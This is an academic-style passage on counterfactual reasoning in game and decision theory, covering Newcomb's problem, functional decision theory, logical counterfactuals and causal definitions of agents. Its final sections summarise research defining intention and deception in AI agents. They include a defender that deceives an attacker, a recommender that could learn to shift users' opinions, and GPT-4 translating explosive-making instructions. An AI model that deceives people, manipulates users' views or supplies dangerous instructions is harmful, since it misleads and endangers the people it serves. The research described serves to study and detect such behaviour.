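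Roger Myerson suggested in 1978 that players are much less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff a lot than mistakes that lower it a little. If player 2 chooses b, player 1 gets 2 by staying out, 1 from R and 0 from L. Slipping to L lowers player 1's payoff more than slipping to R, so almost all slips should be to R. This makes p close to 0, which justifies player 2's choice of b and supports the equilibrium where player 1 stays out.

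### Treating the move as deliberate

*Forward induction* instead assumes that player 1 entered on purpose. Staying out guarantees player 1 a payoff of 2, while R gives at most 1, so a rational player 1 would enter only by choosing L, and only if they expected player 2 to choose a. If player 1 enters, player 2 should therefore infer L and choose a. Player 1 can follow the same argument, and so should enter. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made this kind of reasoning prominent in 1986.

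Player 2 thus has a good argument for a p near 0 and another for a p of 1, although the payoffs are the same in both. The arguments differ in how they explain player 1's entry. One treats it as a tremble, which is much like an intervention because player 1's reasons stay the same and only the act changes. The other, forward induction, backtracks from the entry to different expectations that led player 1 to enter.

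Real players sometimes make moves that a theory rules out, so an experimenter could record how often those who enter use L. That frequency would give player 2 a sound basis for p against someone from the same population. It wouldn't give a value for p when two ideally rational players are certain that entry will not happen, because there are no entries to count.

In *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, Rothe treats a departure from rational play as evidence of irrationality, but argues for leaving open the probability of each kind of irrationality. The other players are then genuinely uncertain about which kind they face. Rothe assumes that rational players are extremely averse to this uncertainty, so they prepare for the worst.

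In this game, a and b each have a worst outcome of 0. If player 2 can choose at random, playing a with probability 0.4 guarantees an average of 1.2 whether player 1 enters with L or R, since 3 × 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 are both 1.2. Player 1 would then expect only 1.2 from L and 0.6 from R, and would stay out. Player 2 can therefore act sensibly without knowing p, but only by adopting a particular attitude to that uncertainty.

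### The dispute over backward induction

Whether an unexpected move reveals something about a player also affects a standard method for solving games. *Backward induction* starts at the last move, works out what a rational player would do there, and then moves back one step at a time. A short game that Stalnaker used shows the difficulty. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop the game or continue. They always receive the same payoff:

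| How the game ends | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 |
| Ann continues and Bob stops | 1 |
| Both continue and Ann stops at her second move | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

At her second move, Ann should continue, because 3 is better than 0. Bob should therefore continue, because he will get 3 instead of 1. So Ann should also continue at her first move, and they both get 3. In 1995 Robert Aumann proved that in games like this, where players always know all the earlier moves and never face a tie, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

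Stalnaker disagreed. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann stops at once, that Bob would have stopped if he had got the chance, and that Ann would have continued at her second move. Ann is rational, because she knows that continuing would get her 1 instead of 2. Bob never moves, so whether he is rational depends on what he would have been justified in doing if Ann had continued.

Aumann judges Bob by what he actually knows, including that Ann would continue at her second move. Bob's plan to stop is then irrational, because it would get him 1 instead of 3. The example therefore doesn't satisfy Aumann's assumptions. Stalnaker judges Bob by what he would believe if Ann had continued. She would have done something that made no sense given what she knew about Bob, and he might conclude that she was liable to do so again. If he thought the probability that she would stop at her second move was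 above 2/3, he would expect less than 1 from continuing, and stopping would be rational.

In 2001 Halpern put both views into one framework. It includes a function that takes a state of the world and a point in the game, and returns the closest state in which play reaches that point. The function obeys three rules:

- Play does reach the point in the state that it returns.
- If play reaches the point anyway, the closest state is the actual one.
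- The players' strategies from that point onwards are the same as in the actual state.

These rules allow Stalnaker's example. In the closest state where Ann continues at her first move, she would still continue at her second. Bob would be wrong to doubt this, but not irrational. Halpern then adds a fourth rule, that if a player has ruled out a strategy for the game from some point on, they would still rule it out if play reached that point. With this rule, Stalnaker's definition of rationality also leads to backward induction.

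Both positions are therefore internally sound, and they differ over whether Bob would keep his beliefs about Ann after her surprising move. If he thought the move was a slip, he would still trust her to continue next time. If he took it as a sign of how she makes decisions, he might not. He can't work out which to believe from rationality alone, but he might be able to from experience of Ann in other games.

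We can't avoid this by intervening on Ann's first move. Bob would see that she had continued, but not that an intervention had made her do it, and any change in his beliefs would be an effect of what he saw. A causal model of the game therefore needs an equation for how Bob interprets a move he was certain Ann wouldn't make. If Ann always stops at once, we can't learn that equation from records of their games.

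## Changing the act, the policy or the program

Bob reacts to Ann's move after she makes it, but someone who can predict a move can react before it happens. The answer to "What if the agent had chosen differently?" then depends on which variable we change. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969.

A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time studied her and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take only that box.

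| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she took both boxes and found the opaque one empty. Would she have been rich if she had taken only the opaque box? If we change her act and nothing before it, the box would still have been empty, and she would have received nothing. If we change the policy that the predictor studied, the predictor would have filled the box with probability 0.99.

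The same ambiguity affects her decision. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. If she considers changing only her act, p stays the same. The opaque box alone is then worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did. If she considers changing her policy, p changes with it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

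Pearl's method can produce either answer, because do(act = one box) and do(policy = one box) are both interventions. They replace different equations, and the method doesn't determine which intervention she should use.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists change the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Like Pearl's, their rule weights the value of each outcome by the probability that it would follow from the act.

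This rule assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would follow. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that without such a fact, the rule can permit a terrible bet. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, and each gets a probability of zero. The rule then gives the bet a value of zero and so permits taking it.

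Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), avoids this by using *dependency hypotheses*. Each hypothesis K specifies what the chances of the outcomes would be under every available act. The chooser works out the value V of an act A under each hypothesis and then takes the average:

Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K).

For the coin, the chances are equal and the average loss is $99.50. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Her act doesn't change the probability of either, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

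When an act could lead to several outcomes, Lewis weights them by their objective chances. Gallow finds that versions of causal decision theory differ mainly in how much they treat as counterfactually determinate. Some allow even the chances to be indeterminate, and use imaging. Interventionist versions stipulate that everything stays fixed except the choice and whatever it causally influences. A chooser has a reason to accept this stipulation, because she wants to know what difference her act would make. Someone interpreting an English sentence may lack that reason.

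*Evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead. If someone takes one box, the predictor probably expected it, so conditioning also gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But conditioning treats all correlations alike, including those that no choice or policy could affect.

In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If the smokers were exactly the people with the lesion, conditioning on the act would give expected values of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, just as in Newcomb's problem. But refraining wouldn't remove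 anybody's lesion, and causal decision theorists say that taking one box likewise wouldn't affect whether the million is there. In a letter to Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) granted that someone who takes both boxes should then bet against finding the million. He argued that this is no reason to regret the choice, because a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

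Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems differ even by the standards of causal decision theory. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would sign a binding agreement to take one box, since signing would make the million more likely. She would refuse to sign one to give up smoking, since that wouldn't make cancer less likely. This shows that it pays to have a policy of taking one box. Some causal decision theorists accept this but still hold that, after the prediction, a chooser who hasn't signed anything should take both boxes.

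### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of this debate is misplaced. Both sides could use conditional probabilities and disagree only about whether to condition on the event of taking both boxes or on an intervention that brings this event about. In a causal graph, an intervention has no causes among the other variables, so it is independent of everything it doesn't affect, including the prediction. Conditioning on the intervention therefore favours taking both boxes, while conditioning on the event favours taking one. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, by Hitchcock, extended the approach to stranger cases, such as those with crystal balls and time travellers.

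But a chooser in Newcomb's problem has little reason to think that she is intervening in this sense. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that if she were, the predictor couldn't predict her choice, and she has no reason to regard herself as an exception to the predictor's record. Stern also describes a possible reply, that only uncaused choices are genuine and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the chooser should choose as if she were intervening, although she is confident that she isn't.

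This reply is hard to accept when the agent is a machine. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that robots still face decisions even if earlier causes fully determine their choices. The predictor's errors could come entirely from an imperfect view of those causes, and then there would be no uncaused event to condition on. Schwarz also considers a chooser whose muscles sometimes reach for one box because of random electromagnetic fluctuations. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but she has no control over them, so she should not evaluate her options by conditioning on them.

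Both objections apply to interventions understood as events that might actually happen. We can still use do(act = one box) to calculate what would follow from an act, just as we replaced the courier's route equation without asking what could have broken it. A robot that knows that its program determines its route can do the same calculation. However, replacing an equation isn't the same as conditioning on an event, so this defence gives up Glymour and Meek's idea that both sides use the same rule.

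Their idea also has a problem when the chooser doesn't know the chances. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), Stern imagines two meteorologists, one of whom is right about the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. Jim puts both chances at 0.8, Kim puts both at 0.4, and they agree that the two events are independent. If we trust them equally, our probability for bad air is 0.6. If we then learn that it rained in New Orleans, the probability that Jim is right rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3, so the probability of bad air rises to about 0.67. Rain in New Orleans is therefore evidence of bad air in Shanghai, even though we are certain that neither affects the other.

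An agent's own intervention can mislead it in the same way. In an example from Schwarz, the agent is certain that the intervention and the outcome are independent, but doesn't know whether both have a chance of 0.9 or both have a chance of 0.1. Conditioning on the intervention raises the agent's probability for the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, solves this by returning to Lewis's formula. The chooser calculates the effect of an intervention within each causal model, then averages the results, weighted by her present confidence in each model. Schwarz replied that this makes interventions redundant, because if the box is certainly full in one model and certainly empty in the other, ordinary conditioning within each model already favours taking both boxes. He later wrote in *IDT again* that Stern had convinced him it was not so easy. Whether conditioning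 can replace intervention depends on how we divide up the models, because if a single model leaves the prediction uncertain, conditioning on the act within it restores the correlation between act and prediction.

Stern's more recent proposal keeps Glymour and Meek's rule but restricts what can count as a genuine choice. Under *chance transparency*, the chooser must be certain of her chance of picking each option, so her choice can't be evidence about which model is right.

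This isn't enough if she has information about the future. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which either smoking or a more dangerous genetic condition could cause. Taking up smoking would make the genetic condition less likely because it would offer another explanation for the low weight, but it can't change the baby's genes. For such cases Stern suggests *chance indifference*, which requires every option to have the same chance.

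Chance indifference is a severe requirement. Under it, a courier that takes the bridge on nine mornings out of ten would never make a genuine choice of route. Stern accepts that people may find such constraints too demanding, and says this could start a new argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach.

### Putting the policy in the graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes explicit which variable is changed. A *mechanised causal graph* gives every ordinary variable an extra node, called its mechanism, whose value sets the variable's probabilities given its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's rule for making that decision. If there is only one decision, this rule is the agent's whole policy.

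For Newcomb's problem, the graph has an arrow from the policy to the act and another from the policy to the mechanism of the prediction. The act and the prediction both affect the money, but the act doesn't affect the prediction. We can then calculate expected utility in three ways:

- Evidential decision theory: E[U | act = a, observations].
- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(act = a), observations].
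- Choosing a policy: E[U | do(policy = π)].

Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the policy to the act, so the supposed act carries no information about the prediction. Intervening on the policy changes the amount of money through both the act and the prediction.

An experimenter could in principle measure the effect of the act by randomly assigning acts to similar choosers in a way that the predictor couldn't foresee. To measure the effect of the policy, the experimenter would randomly assign decision rules before the predictor studied anyone. The first experiment would show that taking both boxes gains $1,000, and the second would show that people with a policy of taking one box average $990,000. Someone who takes one box and someone who takes both can accept both results but disagree about which experiment the chooser's deliberation resembles.

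Policies matter in another way when the agent can see what the predictor did. In *Transparent Newcomb*, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if and only if it predicts that the chooser would take only that box on seeing it full. Once she sees the million, her act gives her no further evidence about it, so evidential and causal decision theorists agree that she should take both boxes. But someone whose policy is to take both usually finds the second box empty, and averages $11,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 if the second box were full, but take it if that box were empty, averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

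MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory *updateless* if the agent chooses a policy without conditioning on its observations. Even an agent that chooses a policy will take the extra $1,000 if it picks the best policy given that the box is full.

The wording of the prediction also matters. Suppose the predictor predicts her act and fills the box if it predicts she will take it alone. She could adopt the rule "take one box if and only if the million isn't there", which would make every prediction wrong. The act and the prediction would depend on each other, so the graph would contain a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making accurate predictions depend on her policy, which includes how she would respond to a full box.

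### One copy or two

Even after we decide to change the policy, we may not know how much else changes. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself in another room. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match Newcomb's problem, with the twin's act in place of the prediction.

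MacDermott and colleagues suppose that both players run the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working policy on each machine. An intervention on "my policy" could then mean either of two operations:

- *Physical*: we change the compiled policy on one machine. The twin's policy stays the same, and the players normally match only because their policies have a common cause in the source code.
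- *Logical*: we change what the source code compiles into everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too.

Under the physical reading, defecting gains the agent an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Under the logical reading, the agent gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. The label "policy" fits both readings, but each has its own causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each variable as well as how to measure it.

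This is the problem of deciding which actions count as interventions. An engineer could overwrite the compiled policy on one machine, or change the shared source and reinstall it on both. An agent that wonders "What if I cooperated?" is doing neither, so we can't determine what the question means by looking at what the agent does to the machines.

Across the three problems, the choice of variable and reading leads to these verdicts:

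| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | its act changes | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Evidential | it learns of its act | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | its own policy changes | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless evidential | it learns of its policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
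| Functional | its policy changes wherever it appears | one box | one box | cooperate |

### Functional decision theory

The last row is Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory*. An agent following this theory thinks of its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Their displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function, meaning that if the function's output were different, both displays would be different. If both calculators also happened to be pink, their colours wouldn't depend on each other in this way.

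A good predictor works from an accurate model of the chooser, so a functional decision theorist treats the prediction as varying with her decision and takes one box. A lesion contains no model of the smoker, so the same theorist holds the risk of cancer fixed and chooses to smoke.

A causal decision theorist may object that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could design such a problem, for example by paying only those who always pick the alphabetically first option. They reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they decide. This reasonably defends the problem's fairness, but it doesn't show that the contents of the box depend on the present decision in a way that should matter to the chooser.

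A more serious difficulty is how to find out what depends on the function. An agent with beliefs P and observations x chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is the value of the outcome and G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that works out what else would be true if any given logical statement were true, but they don't know how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has the right graph, and describe learning it from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet explain how the agent could learn what it needs to know, even in principle. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute, since it requires only correlations.

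Exact copies are the easiest case. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies but has sharply less control over merely similar agents, and they ask how this would work. Suppose a twin runs an earlier release of the same program. Let q be the probability that the twin's act would change with the agent's, and suppose that it otherwise stays fixed. Cooperating then gains q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 on average, so it is better if q is above 0.001. With such a large prize, a rough estimate of q is enough. If mutual cooperation paid only $2,000, and a lone defector got $3,000, q would have to be above 0.5, and the agent would need a much better idea of how alike the programs are.

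### When the other choice is impossible

A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. If an agent knows its own program and everything it has observed, supposing that it chooses a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. Such a supposition is the antecedent of a *logical counterfactual*, a counterfactual whose antecedent is logically impossible.

The methods described so far don't work for such antecedents. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* explains that, in the semantics of Lewis and Stalnaker, a counterfactual is trivially true if its antecedent holds in no possible world. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which couldn't have been fish. On the orthodox view, "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do" are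 both true. Someone choosing between two options can't use a theory on which the rejected option would lead to every outcome.

Imaging also fails, because it moves probability to worlds where the antecedent is true, and no consistent world makes this antecedent true. Conditioning fails because the act has probability zero. The earlier antecedents posed a different problem, since each could be realised in several ways and there were no agreed weights for them.

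Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for it to be false. The comparison is helpful for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own decision, but less so for one that has, because a mathematician who has a proof of the conjecture can no longer treat its falsity as an open possibility.

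The agent could instead ask, "What if I used a different decision function?" This question doesn't contain a contradiction. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem studied the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function had given the other output. It would then face the original difficulty again.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant use a very simple choice to show how an agent that knows its own program can go wrong. The agent can take either $5 or $10, and cares only about money. It knows two programs:

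- *The universe* pays $5 if the agent takes the $5, and $10 if the agent takes the $10.
- *The agent* searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

We would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has six steps:

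1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search will find the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
2. The universe will then pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent will not take the $10, so the second half of P is also true. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by examining the two programs.
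5. According to *Löb's theorem*, if a logical system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
6. So P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" is also true, since it follows directly from the universe's program. Both conditionals are true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The mistake is choosing an act using conditionals that are true for this reason. Demski and Garrabrant call them *spurious counterfactuals*. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's belief about the $10 leads it not to take the $10, which makes the belief true.

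We could instead have the agent search for proofs about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher payoff according to the first proof it finds. In this simple universe it would take the $10. But if we rewrite the universe's program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof can be spurious.

Another idea is to let the agent be slightly unsure what it will do, since its hardware might fail. It can then condition on either act without dividing by zero, but the answers may still be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When this agent conditions on going right, it is therefore assuming that it has been damaged. A damaged agent would probably come to harm in other ways, so the agent expects a terrible outcome from going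 right, wherever the path leads.

An agent could also try each act at random now and then to learn what happens. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat the experiments as a special case and ignore their results. Even then, acting a certain way at random may have different results from acting that way as a rule. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, or might not think it worth punishing, but would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal.

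From outside the problem, we can easily see that the agent should take the $10. We replace the agent's output in the universe's program with 10, run the program, and see that it pays $10. This is the same operation as Pearl's intervention. Demski and Garrabrant respond that we have then already cut the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the same institute, likewise objects that causal decision theory requires a graph with a single node for the agent's action but doesn't explain how to construct one. If the universe's program also contained a twin that computes the same output, we would have to decide whether to replace the twin's output too.

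### Two alternatives to impossible worlds

In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor argues that we should stop looking for a theory of logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X. The robot remembers feeling able to take action Y, but reasoning about a world where A outputs Y must eventually lead to a contradiction.

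One of Taylor's alternatives is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can choose using conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get at least $10". Once it knows that it took X, every conditional about taking Y is trivially true.

This explains why an agent can deliberate even though only one act is possible. But it makes a decision hard to assess after the agent has acted, or when whoever is assessing it can already work out what the agent will do. It also leaves the agent open to spurious counterfactuals if the agent becomes certain of its act too early.

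Taylor prefers the other alternative, *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy, so it would have had code other than A and would have seen that code. This world is consistent, but it requires backtracking, since the programmers must have written different code and something must have led them to do so. Policy-dependent source code also blocks the argument that produces spurious proofs, because an agent that supposes it takes the $10 no longer supposes that it has the code that takes the $5.

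In the comments on Taylor's post, Abram Demski objects that such a world might be very different from ours. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The most plausible world where its program still goes right may be one where this kind of problem rarely comes up and going right usually pays much more, perhaps $100. If the agent gives such worlds a weight of w and otherwise expects $5, it values going right at 5(1 − w) + 100w dollars. This is more than $10 whenever w is above about 0.05, in which case the agent goes right every time and gets $5 instead of $10.

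Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger. If we hold the program fixed, we have to imagine that a program that reliably picks the best option takes the right-hand path, although the left-hand path is obviously better. It is easier to imagine that the agent had a different goal or wasn't a reliable maximiser. Taylor agrees that such worlds may be odd in problematic ways, and compares this to the smoking lesion problem, since the agent would be treating its choice as a sign of what kind of agent it is. Demski finds the idea more plausible after this exchange, but still expects the problem to arise.

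Another commenter suggests a smaller change, based on Pearl's account of counterfactuals. In the other world, the robot's code is A′, which is like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of policy-dependent source code. The change sets w to zero, so going right is worth $5 and the agent goes left, which removes Demski's worry.

But someone still has to choose A′ over all the other programs that return Y. A third commenter, who favours Pearl's approach of editing facts to avoid contradictions, says that different edits can lead to different probabilities, but regards the choice as "design freedom". That is sensible for an engineer whose agent faces the five-and-ten problem alone. The choice matters more if somebody else reads the program. Suppose an agent runs A, which takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and asks what would happen if it ran A′,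 which takes one. Taking one box is worth $990,000 if the predictor would have read A′, but only $10,000 if the predictor would still have read A.

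## Causal definitions of an agent

In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, we already know which part of the model is the agent, but in a real system we may have to find out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a counterfactual definition of an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example of something that isn't an agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

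A thermostat is a borderline case. If we rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room was warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training with rewards) in the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy doesn't change once training ends.

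*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and attributes a little of it to a thermostat that pursues a temperature. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents*.

### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a test using mechanised causal graphs, where each variable has an extra node for the rule that sets it. Suppose a customer pays our courier for each parcel that arrives on time. The route affects the arrival time, which affects the payment. The courier is late on 15% of tunnel trips and 30% of bridge trips. When it would earn the same on both routes, it takes the tunnel.

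We can intervene on a variable or on its mechanism. If we hold up the courier in the tunnel one morning without warning, we intervene on its arrival time, and it has no chance to adapt. If we make the tunnel slower on every trip, including the trips the courier learns from, we intervene on the mechanism for arrival. The test for agency uses changes of the second kind:

| What we change | Route the courier learns to take |
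|---|---|
| Nothing | tunnel |
| The two routes swap their chances of delay | bridge |
| The customer pays only for late parcels | bridge |
| The customer pays for every parcel | tunnel |
| The customer pays for every parcel, and the routes swap their chances of delay | tunnel |
| Both routes are late equally often | tunnel |
| Both routes are late equally often, and the customer pays only for late parcels | tunnel |

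The procedure first tests for arrows by holding all but two nodes fixed, varying one of the two, and checking whether the other responds. In the first three rows, the courier's rule responds to the mechanisms for arrival and payment, so an arrow runs from each mechanism to the rule.

The procedure is then used to find out why the courier responds. When the customer pays for every parcel, the arrival time no longer affects the payment, and the courier stops responding to which route is faster, so it was interested in the arrival time only as a means to the payment. When both routes are late equally often, the route no longer affects the arrival time, and the courier stops responding to what the customer pays for, so it was responding because of the effects its choice could have. The procedure labels the route a *decision*, the payment a *utility* (something the agent values for its own sake)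 and the arrival time an ordinary chance variable.

One change to the effects of the courier's actions is enough for an arrow if it alters the rule, so nobody has to weight the many possible changes. This makes the counterfactual in the definition easier to handle than most, but someone still has to decide which changes to try and how the courier will find out about them.

### What the proof assumes

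Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent has a decision that affects one of its utilities, and its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents.
2. Agents choose optimally after every change of mechanism.
3. An agent breaks ties in a fixed order, so it never changes its policy for no reason.
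4. Only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that the courier's route responded to the payment.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The fourth assumption rules out anything that responds like an agent without being one, so the theorem covers systems made up of ideal agents and passive mechanisms. In other systems, as Kenton and colleagues note, the procedure can label something a decision when it isn't.

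The first assumption fails when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, and the procedure then assigns all their decisions to one agent. The procedure can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only through how another agent responds to its policy.

The method is still useful for exposing mistakes in models of AI systems. One proposal for making content recommenders safer was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The ordinary graph of this system suggests that the recommender has no reason to influence people's opinions. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions, and the recommender will adapt to it. The ordinary graph is the same however the engineers obtain the user model, so we have to add the mechanisms to see the difference.

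### Intention and deception

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using another counterfactual. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent if that action had been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he had been certain to get the money anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car had been certain to burn anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

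The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. We choose some outcomes and some settings of the background factors. In those settings, we fix the outcomes to what they would have been under π, even though the agent follows π̂. The agent intended the outcomes if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with those outcomes fixed,

and if no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have been enough.

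Suppose the courier earns $10 for an on-time delivery and pays a $1 toll in the tunnel. With the original model's chances of delay, the tunnel is worth 0.85 × $10 − $1 = $7.50 on average, and the bridge is worth 0.7 × $10 = $7. The routes give different arrival times only when traffic is heavy and the lane is open, which has probability 0.15. If the bridge also guaranteed on-time delivery on those mornings, it would be worth $8.50, more than the tunnel. The courier therefore intends to be on time on those mornings. It doesn't intend to pay the toll, because a bridge that also cost $1 would be worth only $6.

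The courier is also on time on a morning with light traffic, but it doesn't intentionally cause this, because it would have been on time by either route. Only 0.15 / 0.85, or 18%, of its punctual arrivals are intentional in this sense. If delays on the two routes were independent, with the same overall rates, the figure would be 0.3 × 0.85 / 0.85, or 30%. The definition therefore depends on how the two routes would have turned out on the same morning, which trials of each route can't determine.

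Ward and colleagues interpret the model as the agent's own picture of the world. Since we usually can't inspect that picture, they also give a behavioural test, in which we fix an outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

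Earlier researchers had in effect run this test on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of one of these agents, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy.

The test is harder to apply to language models. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or the sentence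 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In the second case, an intervention meant to set only what the user knew would also have changed GPT-4's goals.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a similar definition of *deception*. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the claim although it is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as it would have acted if it had observed that the claim was true.

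In one example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker attacks only after seeing a retreat. The defender's best policy is never to retreat. If the attacker had been certain not to attack, the defender would have been willing to retreat honestly when weak. The defender therefore intends to prevent an attack, and when it is weak, it does this by making the attacker falsely believe it is strong. Both the intention and the belief depend on what an agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise, so any ambiguity about that situation makes it ambiguous whether the defender deceived the attacker.

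### What an adaptable agent must know

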